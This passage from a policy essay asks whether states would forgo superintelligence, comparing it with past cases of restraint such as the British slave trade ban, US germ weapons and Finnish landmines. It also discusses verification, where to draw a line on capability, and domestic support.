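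A state could also build superintelligence but promise never to use it to destroy other countries. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) recommend that the United States consider this. They too appeal to self-interest, since a rival that feels safe is less likely to attack first. During the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. But a government might abandon its promise once it became vastly more powerful, or once a new president who had never agreed with it took office. The American atomic monopoly is only a partial precedent, because American commanders did not think it gave them a decisive advantage.

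### AI beside the earlier cases

| Case | Value | Substitute | Could the state check on rivals? | Security margin | Domestic support for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slave trade, 1807 | Nearly 2% of national income a year | Other trade, in part | Yes, at sea | Very wide | Large and organised |
| American germ weapons, 1969 | Low | Nuclear weapons | No | Wide | Strong |
| Finnish landmines, since 2022 | Moderate | Other mines and charges, in part | Russia had promised nothing | Narrow | Not enough to keep the ban |
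| AI in general | Very high | None | Hardly at all | Wide for nuclear powers, if deterrence survives | Little for giving it up |
| Superintelligence | Possibly decisive, possibly ruinous | Weaker AI, for many purposes | Partly, while it needs huge data centres | Wide for nuclear powers, if deterrence survives | Broad but untested |

AI in general is a worse candidate for restraint than anything states have given up before. Superintelligence is a better candidate than AI in general because it has a substitute, as germ weapons did, and because nobody's job depends on it yet. The Antarctic mining ban was also easier to agree on because nobody's job depended on mining there.

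It is hard to draw a clear line between superintelligence and the AI that a ban would still allow. Scharre and Lamberth's survey found that states keep to clear rules more easily than vague ones. *The Closing Window* points out that nobody can predict a system's abilities before training it, or reliably measure whether it has become dangerously capable. A government that banned superintelligence might therefore not know which model to stop.

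Domestic support is also hard to judge from polls. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Britain's Dissenters were a much smaller share of the population, but they could help bring down a government. Nobody has yet shown that Americans worried about superintelligence would vote against a president who raced to build it.
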